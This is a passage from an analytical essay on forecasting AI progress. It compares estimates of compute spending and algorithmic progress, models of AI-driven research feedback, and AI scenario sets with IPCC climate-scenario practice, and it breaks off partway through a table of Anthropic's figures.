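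A company presentation from the same month gives a still higher figure of $856 billion for compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, which draws on the *Financial Times*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compares this figure with the February target. The plan assumes that yearly revenue rises from $36 billion to $350 billion over the same period. OpenAI declined to comment on the presentation, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI sees burning through US$278 billion by 2030*, so all these totals rest on unnamed sources or private documents.

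An increase from $600 billion to $856 billion is 43%, but its effect on a proportional forecast depends on when OpenAI spends the money. If spending were 43% higher every year, its growth rate wouldn't change, and the time horizon would get a single boost worth about three months of progress at the old 4x pace. Putting the extra money into later years would raise the growth rate and have a larger effect.

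OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If spending grew at a constant rate from there, it would have to grow about 1.45x a year to total $600 billion over five years, as in the February target, or about 1.65x a year to total $856 billion, as in the July plan. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so compute would grow roughly 1.9x a year under the target and 2.1x under the plan. With the factor of 0.885, the time horizon would then double about every 15 months under the target and every 12 months under the plan. This rough calculation assumes that research keeps a constant share of the total, much of which will go to serving customers.

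Both rates are far below recent growth. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Either growth is about to slow sharply or the plans will rise again, as OpenAI's did twice between February and July.

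The choice of compute measure matters about as much as the revision does. The formula gives a doubling time of 6.8 months if research compute grows 4x a year, as OpenAI's computing power did through 2025, and 10.3 months if it grows 2.5x a year, in line with new capacity worldwide. A compute path can serve as the equivalent of an emissions path only if it specifies whose compute it counts and how much of that compute goes to research.

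## The view that the response to compute is the larger unknown

Two forecasters who agree on how many chips AI developers will buy until 2032 could still give very different dates for the same capability, because they may disagree about how fast algorithms will improve or whether AI systems will speed up algorithmic research. On this view, response uncertainty already exceeds scenario uncertainty at the dates most AI forecasts cover, so specifying the compute path removes only the smaller part of the spread.

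### Three estimates of algorithmic progress

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3x to 60x a year. At 60x, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by more than 98% each year.

The lowest figure comes from a 2024 analysis by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere, who used language models from 2012 to 2023. They took a formula that predicts a model's error in guessing text from its size and amount of training data, and let both quantities grow by a fixed percentage each year, so that a newer model could behave as if it were larger than it was. The best-fitting growth rates imply 3x a year. This figure covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It is also highly uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x in a February 2026 Epoch AI survey of the estimates.

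Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced the error in guessing text with a capability score. They combined results from many benchmarks into one scale, so they could compare models that had never taken the same test. To get from there to algorithmic progress, they assumed a straight line:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

They estimated the slope k from a dozen Llama models and then worked out b for the other models. The rise in b over time, divided by k, gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Their main estimate is 6x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x.

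Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the slope, k. Suppose training compute grew 4x a year and the central estimate of k implies algorithmic progress of 6x a year. If the true slope were 50% steeper, compute would explain more of the gain in capability, and the estimate for algorithms would fall to about 2x. If it were 40% shallower, the estimate would rise to about 50x. A dozen models from one developer are too few to estimate the slope much more precisely than that.

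The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, the researcher took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them to see how fast the compute requirement fell. This method doesn't use a slope. The median across levels was 16x a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's judgement was about 60x. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2x to about 30,000x, which gives little confidence in the average. The researcher's overall expectation was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

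### Whether they measure the same thing

MIRI measures *catch-up*, the speed at which developers learn to reproduce an existing result with less compute. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the stronger model's compute isn't counted. A forecaster with a compute path instead needs to know how much further the leading developers get with a given amount of compute because their methods have improved. This is hard to observe, since nobody in 2015 trained an enormous model with the methods of 2015.

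Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's outputs, from their main analysis for roughly this reason. But the choice of method also matters. When they tracked the falling compute requirement directly, much as MIRI did, they got a central estimate of 10x and a range of 2x to 400x.

| Estimate | Models | Measure of performance | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
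| 2024 analysis | 2012–2023, pre-training only | Error in predicting text | 3x |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Mostly pre-training, distilled models excluded | Combined benchmark score | 6x |
| MIRI | 2023–2025, catch-up | A different benchmark index | 16–60x |

Estimates that agree may also refer to different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months. One is about the compute needed to train a model, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the third is based on the price of running models.

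Epoch AI's survey put software progress at around 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, but described this as a guess that might change from day to day. It uses "software" rather than "algorithmic" because better training data may well explain much of the gain.

His other suspicion, that some improvements save more compute the larger the model is, is a bigger problem for a conditional forecast. In one set of experiments, the Transformer (the design behind current language models) needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ training operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern continued, a developer whose compute grew 4x a year would appear to make about 1.8x a year of algorithmic progress without inventing anything, and one whose compute grew 2x a year would appear to make about 1.3x. The experiments stop at 10¹⁸ operations, five orders of magnitude below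 the models to which the results are applied, so this is suggestive at best. If it holds, the response to compute depends on the path compute takes, and the interaction term that climate scientists can ignore might be large for AI.

### How much the disagreement matters for a forecast

Over five years, progress at 3x a year multiplies effective compute by 243, and progress at 20x a year multiplies it by 3.2 million. Only part of this gap carries over to a forecast of the time horizon, because researchers have already observed how fast the time horizon grew. If algorithms improved faster than people thought, each doubling of effective compute must have lengthened the time horizon by less.

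The formula from Whitfill and colleagues shows how much of the disagreement survives. Take a past in which compute grew 4x a year and the time horizon doubled every seven months. As long as compute keeps growing at 4x, every estimate of algorithmic progress gives the same forecast. If compute growth falls to 2x, the new doubling time is as follows:

| Past algorithmic progress | If algorithms keep improving at the old rate | If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute |
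|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 9.7 months | 14 months |
| 20x a year | 8.3 months | 14 months |

Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute makes a difference of four to six months, while the rate of past progress makes a difference of little more than one. For this purpose, forecasters should therefore be less concerned with whether that rate was 3x or 20x than with what produces better algorithms, and in particular what happens when AI systems produce them.

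### Feedback from AI that does AI research

When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their model, research effort becomes E^(1−α) × L^α, where E is experimental compute, L is labour and α is labour's weight. With A for the quality of algorithms, this gives

growth of A ∝ (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ / A^β

Now suppose that AI systems supply the labour. If better algorithms let the same chips run proportionally more or better AI researchers, then L ∝ A, and

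growth of A ∝ E^((1−α)λ) × A^(αλ−β)

Hold experimental compute fixed, and everything depends on the exponent of A. If αλ is smaller than β, each improvement makes the next proportional gain slower, and growth fades. If αλ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. At fixed compute, growth therefore accelerates only if

α × (λ/β) > 1

The published estimates that Whitfill and colleagues use are 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, which multiply to 0.64. They refer to human researchers at OpenAI, and applying them to AI labour is a leap that Whitfill and colleagues themselves don't make. A higher value of λ/β changes the verdict, and so does a higher value of α:

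| λ/β | Product with α = 0.67 | Product with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 1.39 | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| 2 (hypothetical) | 1.34 | 2 |

The middle row uses the central estimates from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The model behind these estimates treats research as fully automated and lets effort grow in proportion to A, which is equivalent to α = 1, so it predicts an explosion. If experimental compute had a weight of a third, the same λ/β would fall just short of producing an explosion. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the compute path and on how fast ideas get harder to find, but still disagree about whether an explosion occurs.

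The case for taking the loop seriously rests on how many researchers AI could supply. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ now. The paper also acknowledges diminishing returns, since extra researchers duplicate each other's work or can't usefully divide it.

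Setting L ∝ A does not separate two effects of better technology. It lets a chip do more of the research tasks that AI can already perform, and it widens the set of tasks that AI can perform. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two effects separately and assumes that some tasks always remain for humans. The estimates of algorithmic progress also concern the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one.

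### Why a threshold makes variance a poor summary

Even below the threshold, the loop speeds up algorithmic progress. If experimental compute keeps growing, algorithms settle at a steady growth rate that is 1/(1−p) times what it would be without AI labour, where p is the product α × (λ/β). At p = 0.64 this factor is about 2.8. It falls to 1.8 if p is 0.2 lower and rises to 6.3 if p is 0.2 higher, so a symmetrical error bar on p produces a lopsided one on the growth rate. Above p = 1 there is no steady rate.

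Above the threshold, the equations reach infinity at a finite date. Nobody takes that literally, since it shows where the model stops applying, but the date is a convenient marker. With full automation, it falls 1/[(λ−β) × g] after the start, where g is the initial growth rate of A. If A initially doubles every 4.5 months and λ − β is 0.39, the date is about 17 months away. If λ − β is a tenth of that, the date is about 14 years away, and at a hundredth, about 139 years.

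These long waits dominate the average. If a forecaster thinks values just above the threshold are at all likely, the probability of waiting longer than a time t falls only in proportion to 1/t at long waits, which is too slow for the average to converge. Li and colleagues prove that this makes the expected wait infinite in a model where improvements arrive at random, even if an explosion is certain to happen eventually. The variance is also infinite, so it can't be meaningfully divided into shares. They stress that their calculations are not forecasts of AI development, but the same problem arises in any model with a threshold of this kind.

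A forecast of capability at a fixed date avoids the infinite wait but can have two peaks. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the loop fades and capability reaches about 10 on some scale, and a 40% chance that it takes off and capability reaches about 20, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The overall mean is 14 and the overall standard deviation is 5, but the summary "14, give or take 5" is accurate but misleading, because hardly any probability lies near 14. Of the total variance of 25, 24 comes from not knowing which case applies. The forecaster would do better to report the two probabilities with a separate range for each case.

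Observers might not be able to tell from the trend in time which case applies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, and notes that a system can cross it before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see to distinguish steady from accelerating research. With their illustrative value of 0.39 for λ − β, improvements of 10% each and a 5% error rate, their formula gives about 29 improvements, by which point algorithms would be about 16 times as efficient. Real observers don't have a dated list of every improvement, so they would need longer.

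### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a model in December 2025 that turns assumptions like these into dates. It takes future compute and human research staffing as given. Coding labour from human programmers and AI systems combines with experimental compute to determine how many experiments get done. Skill at choosing experiments, which the modellers call research taste, determines how much each one contributes. Better software from this research and more training compute both raise effective compute.

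Effective compute then feeds back, because as it grows, AI systems take over more of the coding and later improve in research taste. This growth also lengthens the time horizon, which the model uses to date its first milestone, the Automated Coder. An Automated Coder is an AI system that can do all of a developer's coding at a practical cost. The forecaster has to specify how long a time horizon such a system needs.

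Much of the spread in the date comes from three settings: the present doubling time of the time horizon, the horizon required, and a growth factor for the difficulty of each doubling. A factor of 0.9 means that each doubling needs 10% less progress than the one before. If effective compute grew steadily, n doublings would take

D × (1 − fⁿ) / (1 − f)

where D is the length of the first doubling and f is the factor. With D at 5.5 months, and starting from a horizon of 16 hours, the wait in years would be:

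| Factor f | Until a horizon of about 1 working year (7 doublings) | Until a horizon of about 16 working years (11 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 1.1 | 4.3 | 8.5 |

This leaves out the feedback and is much simpler than the real model, but it shows how far the settings can move a date while compute follows a single path. The settings also interact, so the longer requirement adds less than a year at a factor of 0.9 but more than four years at 1.1. At 0.9, the horizon would become infinite after 55 months, though nobody should take that date literally either. After the Automated Coder, the pace depends more on how fast research taste improves and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

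The 5.5-month figure was one modeller's median at publication. The modeller set it slower than the latest trend to allow for the chance that part of the recent acceleration was temporary. Critics had suggested this, citing one-off gains from expert-written training data and from letting models work longer on each problem. The group's April 2026 update put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. A first doubling of 4 months would reduce every entry in the table by 27%.

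With the same modeller's median settings, AI was speeding up software research by only about 1.1x at publication, and the modellers did not attribute the pace of progress at that time to feedback. The early dates depend on a feedback loop that was still weak when the group wrote the model.

The model's dates are conditional on the paths for compute and staff and on a hypothetical extension of METR's test suite, because the existing tasks are too short to measure the horizons in question. The model also doesn't explicitly represent a shortage of data. One of the modellers accounted for this by making his overall forecast later than the model's output, so that forecast isn't a pure conditional projection.

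### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the loop instead of assuming it. They ask whether AI capabilities could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour. Their condition is a product of three factors:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

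The return to research is again λ/β. The other two factors together replace α, so Cunningham and colleagues don't need to assume that AI labour grows in proportion to A.

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be 3x a year, which gives a return of 1. For the last factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score that rises by about 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of effective compute rises by 1. The condition then holds if each additional point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

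Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for the middle factor, which is the hardest to estimate. As a rough check, they compare two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Around the time of the earlier model, studies had found no conclusive gain in engineers' productivity from AI. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a gain of about 4x, in a survey for another of its models. A 4x gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They consider 4x very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

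The conclusion is less secure than the gap between the 9% average and the 15% threshold suggests. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and they believe the return has been rising. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, the return over those points would be about 19% a point, well over the threshold.

The threshold also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If progress were 10x a year and nothing else changed, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the measured 9%. Other estimates would probably change too, since faster algorithmic progress in the past would imply that each unit of effective compute did less for capability. Research effort may also have grown faster than 3x. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.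 Still, the calibration gives little assurance about 2028, because an accepted estimate of one input could overturn it.

Two of these researchers take much the same view in a research note for METR (2026), where they consider the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop. They list several bottlenecks that might cause an acceleration to die out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 were similarly divided. The median probability that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong records, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

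### Bottlenecks in compute

The strongest objections to the idea of a runaway loop rest on the claim that it needs more compute to keep going. The formula with E^(1−α) × L^α already includes compute, but it favours the loop because it keeps labour's weight, α, at 0.67 however scarce compute becomes. Adding a million AI researchers therefore still helps even when a million already share one small cluster. If labour and experiments are stronger complements than the formula assumes, α falls as AI researchers multiply, and a loop that starts above the threshold can drop below it.

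Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate from company data how well labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive. They suggest that developers could run experiments in which teams receive random amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers or twice the compute. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found potential constraints in 16 interview transcripts. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. Some of those who raised compute saw it as an engineering problem that more scaling would solve.

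Training compute could also be a bottleneck. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If compute then stopped growing, capability would stall at T², however good the AI researchers were. This case takes the scale-dependence in the Transformer experiments to its limit, and it would again make the path of compute the deciding factor.

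A bottleneck can also lie within the software. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI systems are good at improving only one. Even if they improved it until it needed no compute, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI systems probably help most where results are easy to check. For the same reason, they think progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow skills such as coding and mathematics in the near term than across the economy. A forecaster who measures progress by software tasks could then see a takeoff that one who measures it by economic output would miss.

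Epoch AI's survey concludes that an explosion is unlikely, mainly because compute bottlenecks are likely to be strong. Its forecast still has two peaks, with about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year.

### Limits to parallel research

More compute wouldn't remove every limit. In a July 2026 report, which Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarises, the economist Phil Trammell argues that progress may stall because it is hard to divide research among millions of AI researchers, coordinate them and combine their results. He calls the technology for doing this a missing parameter in models of an intelligence explosion.

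The exponent λ in the idea-production equation is a crude version of that parameter. It measures how much faster ideas arrive when research effort grows. At the estimated value of 1.40, doubling the effort produces ideas about 2.6 times as fast. If dividing the work among far more researchers halved λ to 0.7, λ/β would fall from 1.39 to 0.69, and the loop would fade even with research fully automated. Estimates of λ come from a period when research organisations employed at most thousands of people, so there is no direct evidence for its value with millions.

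## Scenarios without probabilities, and the case for adding them

Governments have to plan for AI while forecasters still disagree about whether progress will slow down or accelerate sharply. Many planners respond by describing several very different futures and asking how a policy would fare in each, without forecasting which will happen. They think that assigning a probability to each future would imply knowledge that nobody has, and that officials might prepare for the one rated most likely and neglect the rest.

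The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents scenarios without probabilities. The office distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. It wants government departments to use the scenarios to find weak points in their plans, so it left out both likelihoods and any intervention by the UK government.

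### How planners built three sets of AI scenarios

The office built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It chose five critical uncertainties (important factors that are hard to predict) and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 possible combinations. The office removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. In 2026 the office updated the scenarios with new evidence and narratives, and scored each from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation.

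The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published five scenarios in July 2025, ranging from a new AI winter (a long slump in progress) to an intelligence explosion. It began with 25 developments that could change major decisions and kept nine, treating each as a yes-or-no variable. One is whether AI speeds up AI research as a whole at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree on binding limits to AI development. Of the 512 possible combinations, CFG discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest by similarity.

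CFG chose its nine variables to be as causally independent as possible. It therefore left out chip supply, a shortage of training data, a global recession and a disruption of chip production in Taiwan. It classed these as "upstream" because they matter largely through their effect on other variables, such as whether AI research becomes automated. Leaving them out keeps the set small, but a climate modeller would use upstream variables to define a scenario.

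Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, describe four futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They score each one on nine capability indicators, from language to robotics, and illustrate it with time horizons. For software engineering, they start from a horizon of 137 minutes that doubles every seven months:

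- If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stays there.
- If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
- If it continues, the doubling time doesn't change.
- If it accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

These percentages play the same role as the growth factor in the AI Futures model. With that model's simplified formula and a first doubling of seven months, the horizon would reach one month after roughly 3.4 years if progress accelerates, 4.9 years if it continues and 15 years if it slows. Hobbs and colleagues count a month as a full calendar month, about 730 hours. They concede that the 10% is fairly arbitrary.

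| Set | What defines a scenario | Where compute comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Scores on six uncertainties, including capability | As a reason for slow progress in the narrative |
| CFG | Nine developments that happen or don't, including automated AI research | As an upstream driver outside the core set |
| Hobbs and colleagues | The rate of progress in capability | As one of several possible causes |

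### Input scenarios and outcome scenarios

All three sets vary AI capability, or something very close to it. A climate scientist who worked this way would choose a 2 °C world and a 4 °C world and then write a history that led to each. Emissions scenarios instead specify an input, from which climate models calculate the warming.

Two of the British scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, have a capability score of 1, the lowest, and in both, progress slows after 2028. In Slow Burn the causes are a shortage of compute, the limits of current designs and a lack of specialised data. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce. The office fixes the score before anyone drafts the narrative, so the shortage explains the slowdown but doesn't determine its size, and readers can't use the scenarios to work out how much progress would slow if the shortage were half as large.

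Outcome scenarios also combine futures that a planner may need to keep apart. In the OECD set, progress could stall because investors withdraw, or because current methods reach their limits while investment stays high. AI systems would be equally capable in both cases, but an official planning the electricity supply would want to know which to expect, since data centres might stand idle if investors withdraw and would keep multiplying if investment stays high.

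For the same reason, researchers can't divide the uncertainty in such a set into the three parts climate scientists use. A scenario that specifies the outcome has no response uncertainty, so researchers would have to attribute all the variance to the choice of scenario, however much forecasters disagreed about what compute achieves.

New data can also quickly overtake an outcome scenario. In the OECD's stalling scenario, the software time horizon in 2030 is about four hours. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. By that month, the measured horizon had already reached 12 hours, according to the Government Office for Science. Progress has passed the scenario's level, though it could still stall at a higher one. If the scenarios had been compute paths, the same measurement would have changed the estimate of how capabilities respond to compute,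 but not the paths themselves.

Outcome scenarios can still be useful. An education ministry asking how schools would cope if AI could do most office work doesn't need to know how many chips that AI required.

### What a compute scenario would have to specify

Epoch AI's three scenarios for the cost of the largest computing cluster come closer to climate practice, though they don't project capability. A full set of input scenarios would need yearly figures. Besides stating whose compute they count and how much of it goes to research, the designers would have to settle three things that the existing sets avoid:

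- *The unit.* A path in dollars also needs an assumption about how much computing power a dollar buys each year.
- *The starting point.* The CMIP7 emissions match observations up to 2023, and the scenarios separate only after 2026. Compute paths would need equally recent data, or they would be wrong before anyone used them.
- *The exclusions.* The designers would have to say whether spending may respond to AI progress and which government policies they assume.

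CFG's upstream events could supply the storylines for these paths, once the designers had turned a recession or a chip shortage into yearly figures.

The outcomes of Slow Burn could then be calculated. Suppose a leading developer's research compute grows only 1.5x a year from 2028 to 2030. Under the formula from Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon grows about threefold over those three years if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, and about tenfold if algorithms keep improving at 3.7x a year regardless. If compute instead grows 3x a year, the time horizon grows about 18-fold in the first case and 27-fold in the second. The scenario designer chooses the growth of compute, and the range of outcomes shows the disagreement about algorithms.

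### The climate dispute of 2001

An input scenario does not specify how likely its path is. Climate scientists argued over this omission after the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* and called them "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". When the IPCC next projected warming from 1990 to 2100, the top of its range rose from 3.5 °C to 5.8 °C. The new maximum apparently came from combining the highest emissions with the most sensitive climate. Nobody could calculate how likely that combination was, because the emissions scenarios had no probabilities. If each had a one-in-ten chance and the two were independent, the chance of both would be one in a hundred.

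In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Schneider (2001) argued that people who want to combat warming must first assess how likely it is. According to the IPCC (2007), he expected users without probabilities to pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat all of them as equally likely. Decision-makers would also assign their own probabilities, without the techniques experts have for controlling bias.

Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) took the opposite position in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". The IPCC explains this position in terms of deep uncertainty, meaning that experts don't know, or don't agree on, the right models, the values to put into them or how the parts interact. The probabilities they state may therefore misrepresent what they know.

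Other researchers produced probabilities anyway. One team estimated a 90% range for warming of 1.1–4.5 °C. Another estimated 1.7–4.9 °C by assuming that 35 emissions scenarios were equally likely, one of the practices Schneider had warned about.

The IPCC accepts that every method of weighting future emissions requires subjective judgement. The dispute is therefore about whether experts' guesses are better than the ones users will otherwise make.

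### RCP8.5 and the narrower CMIP7 range

The history of RCP8.5, the highest pathway in CMIP5, mostly supports Schneider. Many researchers and journalists presented it as "business as usual", the course the world would follow without new climate policies. In a 2020 commentary in *Nature*, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters urged people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, repeats that the old high-end scenarios were always estimates of the worst case.

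The CMIP7 designers have now dropped scenarios with emissions that high. Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. Median warming in 2100 ranges from 1.6 to 3.3 °C across the seven new scenarios, compared with 1.5 to 4.7 °C across the old ones. The low end rose because the lowest of the old scenarios assumed that emissions would fall rapidly after 2020, and they did not. The high end fell because the designers no longer consider the highest of the old emissions plausible, given cheaper renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions.

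Present policies lead to about 1.7 °C less warming than the highest CMIP6 scenario. Hausfather attributes only roughly 0.7 °C of that gap to progress in cutting emissions, and the other 1 °C to the high scenario never having been particularly likely. The narrower range also refers only to medians. In the new High scenario, the 5–95% range is 2.6 to 4.4 °C, so warming could still exceed 4 °C if climate sensitivity is high.

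The designers say that the Medium scenario should not be read as the most likely one. They do judge all seven to be plausible, though, and that is already a coarse judgement of likelihood. It gives the old high emissions a weight close to zero and leaves the seven remaining scenarios unranked. (They allow that the future might fall outside their range.)

### What happens when users average the scenarios

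The seven medians average 2.3 °C, but this is not a best estimate of warming in 2100, because the average depends on how many scenarios the designers placed in each part of the range. Three of the seven medians are at 1.8 °C or below. The five main CMIP6 scenarios average about 2.9 °C if the new Medium scenario is used in place of SSP2-4.5, which has similar emissions. The average therefore fell by 0.6 °C largely because a committee chose a different set of scenarios.

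AI scenario sets have the same problem. CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, exist but large-scale misuse doesn't occur. It said it did so because these futures are less relevant to policy, not because they are unlikely. The share of CFG scenarios that contain misuse therefore doesn't indicate how probable misuse is.

The partition of variance also gives every scenario the same probability in effect, because its formula for scenario uncertainty, S, divides by the number of scenarios. The calculation below uses Hausfather's figures for 2100 to show how much this matters. It treats each 5–95% range as a normal distribution, ignores internal variability and splits the probability not assigned to Medium equally among the other six scenarios. M is response uncertainty, and both S and M are variances in °C².

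| Probability of the Medium scenario | S | M | Scenario share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in seven, like the others | 0.39 | 0.24 | 62% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 55% |
| 80% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 36% |

Scenario uncertainty is larger than response uncertainty if the scenarios are weighted equally, but smaller if Medium is 80% likely. Partitioning the uncertainty without assigning probabilities is therefore not neutral, and two forecasters with the same compute paths and the same models of the response could disagree about which source is larger.

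### Why decisions need weights

Forecasters reply to the planners that any decision implies a probability, even if nobody states it. Suppose a government can spend 10 on a precaution that prevents a loss of 100 if AI progress takes off and does nothing otherwise. On average, the precaution pays for itself if the chance of a takeoff is above 10%. Officials who reject it are acting as if the chance were lower, unless they have another reason to reject it.

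Planners can reply that some policies do best in every scenario and need no weights. For other policies, they can minimise the greatest regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. Skipping the precaution risks a regret of 90, and buying it risks only 10. Under this rule they would buy it whether the chance of a takeoff is 50% or one in a million. The decision then depends on whether someone found the takeoff scenario plausible enough to include.

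It is also hard to keep likelihoods out of a scenario report. The Government Office for Science expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, but in its Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at the frontier. A reader could reasonably conclude that the office considers Open Frontier less likely than a concentrated market, but couldn't tell by how much.

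The EDHEC Climate Institute similarly argues that the climate scenarios used in financial regulation and investment can't properly inform decisions about risk because they usually have no probabilities. Its researchers derived probabilities from 5,905 estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide, taken from 207 studies. They used two methods, one based on expert assessments of carbon pricing and another that needs few prior assumptions. Both gave similar results, with median warming of around 2.7 °C by 2100, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both methods used the same estimates.

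AI forecasters have far fewer than 207 studies to draw on, and the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict progress to 2030. These are good reasons to distrust a single set of weights, but a planner can use a range instead. If credible forecasters put the chance of a takeoff anywhere between 15% and 50%, the precaution is worth taking at every value in that range. If their estimates run from 2% to 50%, the decision depends on which estimate is right, so the planner knows to investigate that probability.

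### RAND's case for conditional questions

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) partly agree with the planners. They want officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. They note that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. They also recommend concrete triggers for reassessment. For example, if AI systems could complete software projects of several weeks on their own, officials would have to revise plans that assume slow progress.

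Sarma and colleagues also object to unconditional forecasts, with or without scenarios, because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell from that figure whether a particular decision would change it. They therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how expected timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios.

RAND discloses that large language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting of the report by Sarma and colleagues, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The case for conditional questions doesn't depend on who drafted the report. But Sarma and colleagues also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which include the three companies that made these models.

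Forecasters could estimate the chance of a one-month time horizon by the end of 2029 if the leading developer's compute less than doubles in 2027. An outcome scenario, such as one in which progress slows, isn't a useful condition because it already gives forecasters most of the answer. With input scenarios, forecasters can give the probability of each scenario separately from what they expect to follow, as respondents to one survey have done. Readers who disagree with those probabilities can then substitute their own and keep the conditional forecasts.

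## The objection that investment responds to AI progress

Readers can assign their own probabilities to the compute paths and keep the conditional forecasts only if the two are independent, and they may not be. Capable AI systems earn revenue, revenue pays for more compute, and serious incidents lead developers to pause training. The compute path would then be endogenous, meaning that it depends on the progress forecasters want to predict from it. A path on which compute quadruples every year until 2032 implies that AI systems stay useful enough for someone to keep paying, so it is unlikely to occur alongside disappointing systems.

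### Revenue and spending on compute

Anthropic provides some of the clearest figures, because it published its accounts in October 2026 ahead of a planned stock market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives these totals:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
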